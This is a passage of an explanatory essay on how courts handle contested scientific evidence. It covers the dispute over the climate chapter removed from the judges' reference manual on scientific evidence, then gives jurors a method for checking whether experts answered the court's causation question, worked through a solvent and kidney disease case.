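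Distinguishing general from specific causation helps clarify this dispute. Whether people have warmed the climate is a general question, and the evidence that they have is overwhelming. Whether one oil company's emissions caused a particular city's flood damage is a specific question, and much closer to what the lawsuits are about. Wentz and Horton (2026), in *Authors' Defense of the "Reference Guide on Climate Science"*, say that they presented only the human cause of climate change as settled and took no position on specific injuries.

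The critics' letter blurred this difference by quoting the chapter as saying that "it is possible to quantify" the human contribution to specific damages and losses. The Connecticut Attorney General (2026) points out that the full sentence says this is possible "in some cases". Even so, the chapter went beyond general science when it discussed how courts might use such research, and a reader could fairly ask who should write that part.

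Later evidence made this a better question. *"Behind the Scenes" at the National Academies* (Pielke 2026), by a critic of the chapter, draws on emails released by Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee. The Academies had invited Michael Burger, a lawyer who represents local governments suing oil companies. The manual's committee decided that he should not be an author because of that work, but he went on contributing "behind the scenes". The emails come from a partisan source but, if complete, they describe a serious breach of the committee's decision. They do not show that the chapter's account of climate science is wrong.

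Both sides had a point about who may describe a field. David Faigman, a law school dean quoted in Eos' *Climate Science Has No Place in Scientific Reference Manual for Judges* (2026), says that a chapter on the measles vaccine would not have to include the vaccine's opponents. Otherwise anyone could make a settled question look open by filing a lawsuit about it. But a camp that helps write the judges' handbook gains an advantage, because its opponents cannot cross-examine the handbook. A sensible compromise would bar anyone with a stake in current cases from drafting the handbook, keep the legal questions separate from the science, and publish objections with the authors' replies.

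Removing the chapter did not make the courts neutral. In an open letter quoted in *Political Attack*, 28 of the manual's co-authors said that judges would now lack a tool for evaluating the parties' framing and their paid witnesses. The manual still contains a general chapter, "How Science Works", which advises judges to ask how representative each expert's view is, so they can tell whether the science is unsettled or one side has recruited experts whom most of their colleagues would reject. *Manual for judges saying “How Science Works” is very wrong* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog that disputes mainstream climate science, calls for that chapter to be removed too.

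### What a juror can do

A juror cannot look up the science at home, appoint a panel or change the question. But she can write the question down in the judge's words, and beside it the question each expert actually answered. Suppose the worker with kidney disease has sued the solvent's maker:

| | What the witness said | What it answers |
|---|---|---|
| The court's question | | Did the solvent, more likely than not, cause this man's disease? |
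| Worker's expert | The solvent damages kidneys in rats at high doses | Could it cause the disease in people? Perhaps |
| Company's expert | Nobody can tell what caused one person's disease | Can science be certain about one case? No |

Neither expert has answered the court's question. The company's expert may have set a higher standard than the law does, since the worker has to show only that the solvent is the more likely explanation. The juror should look for evidence that helps answer the question, such as how much solvent the man breathed in and whether he had other risk factors. If her court allows jurors to submit questions, she could ask, "Given his exposure, do you think the solvent is more likely than not the cause, and why?"

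If no other evidence fills the gap, the worker loses because he has the burden of proof. That verdict does not mean the solvent is safe, and a regulator with a different burden of proof could reasonably restrict it. If the company argues that the worker is partly to blame because he ignored safety instructions, it will usually have to prove that he did. Expert testimony that masks reduce exposure does not show that he failed to wear one.
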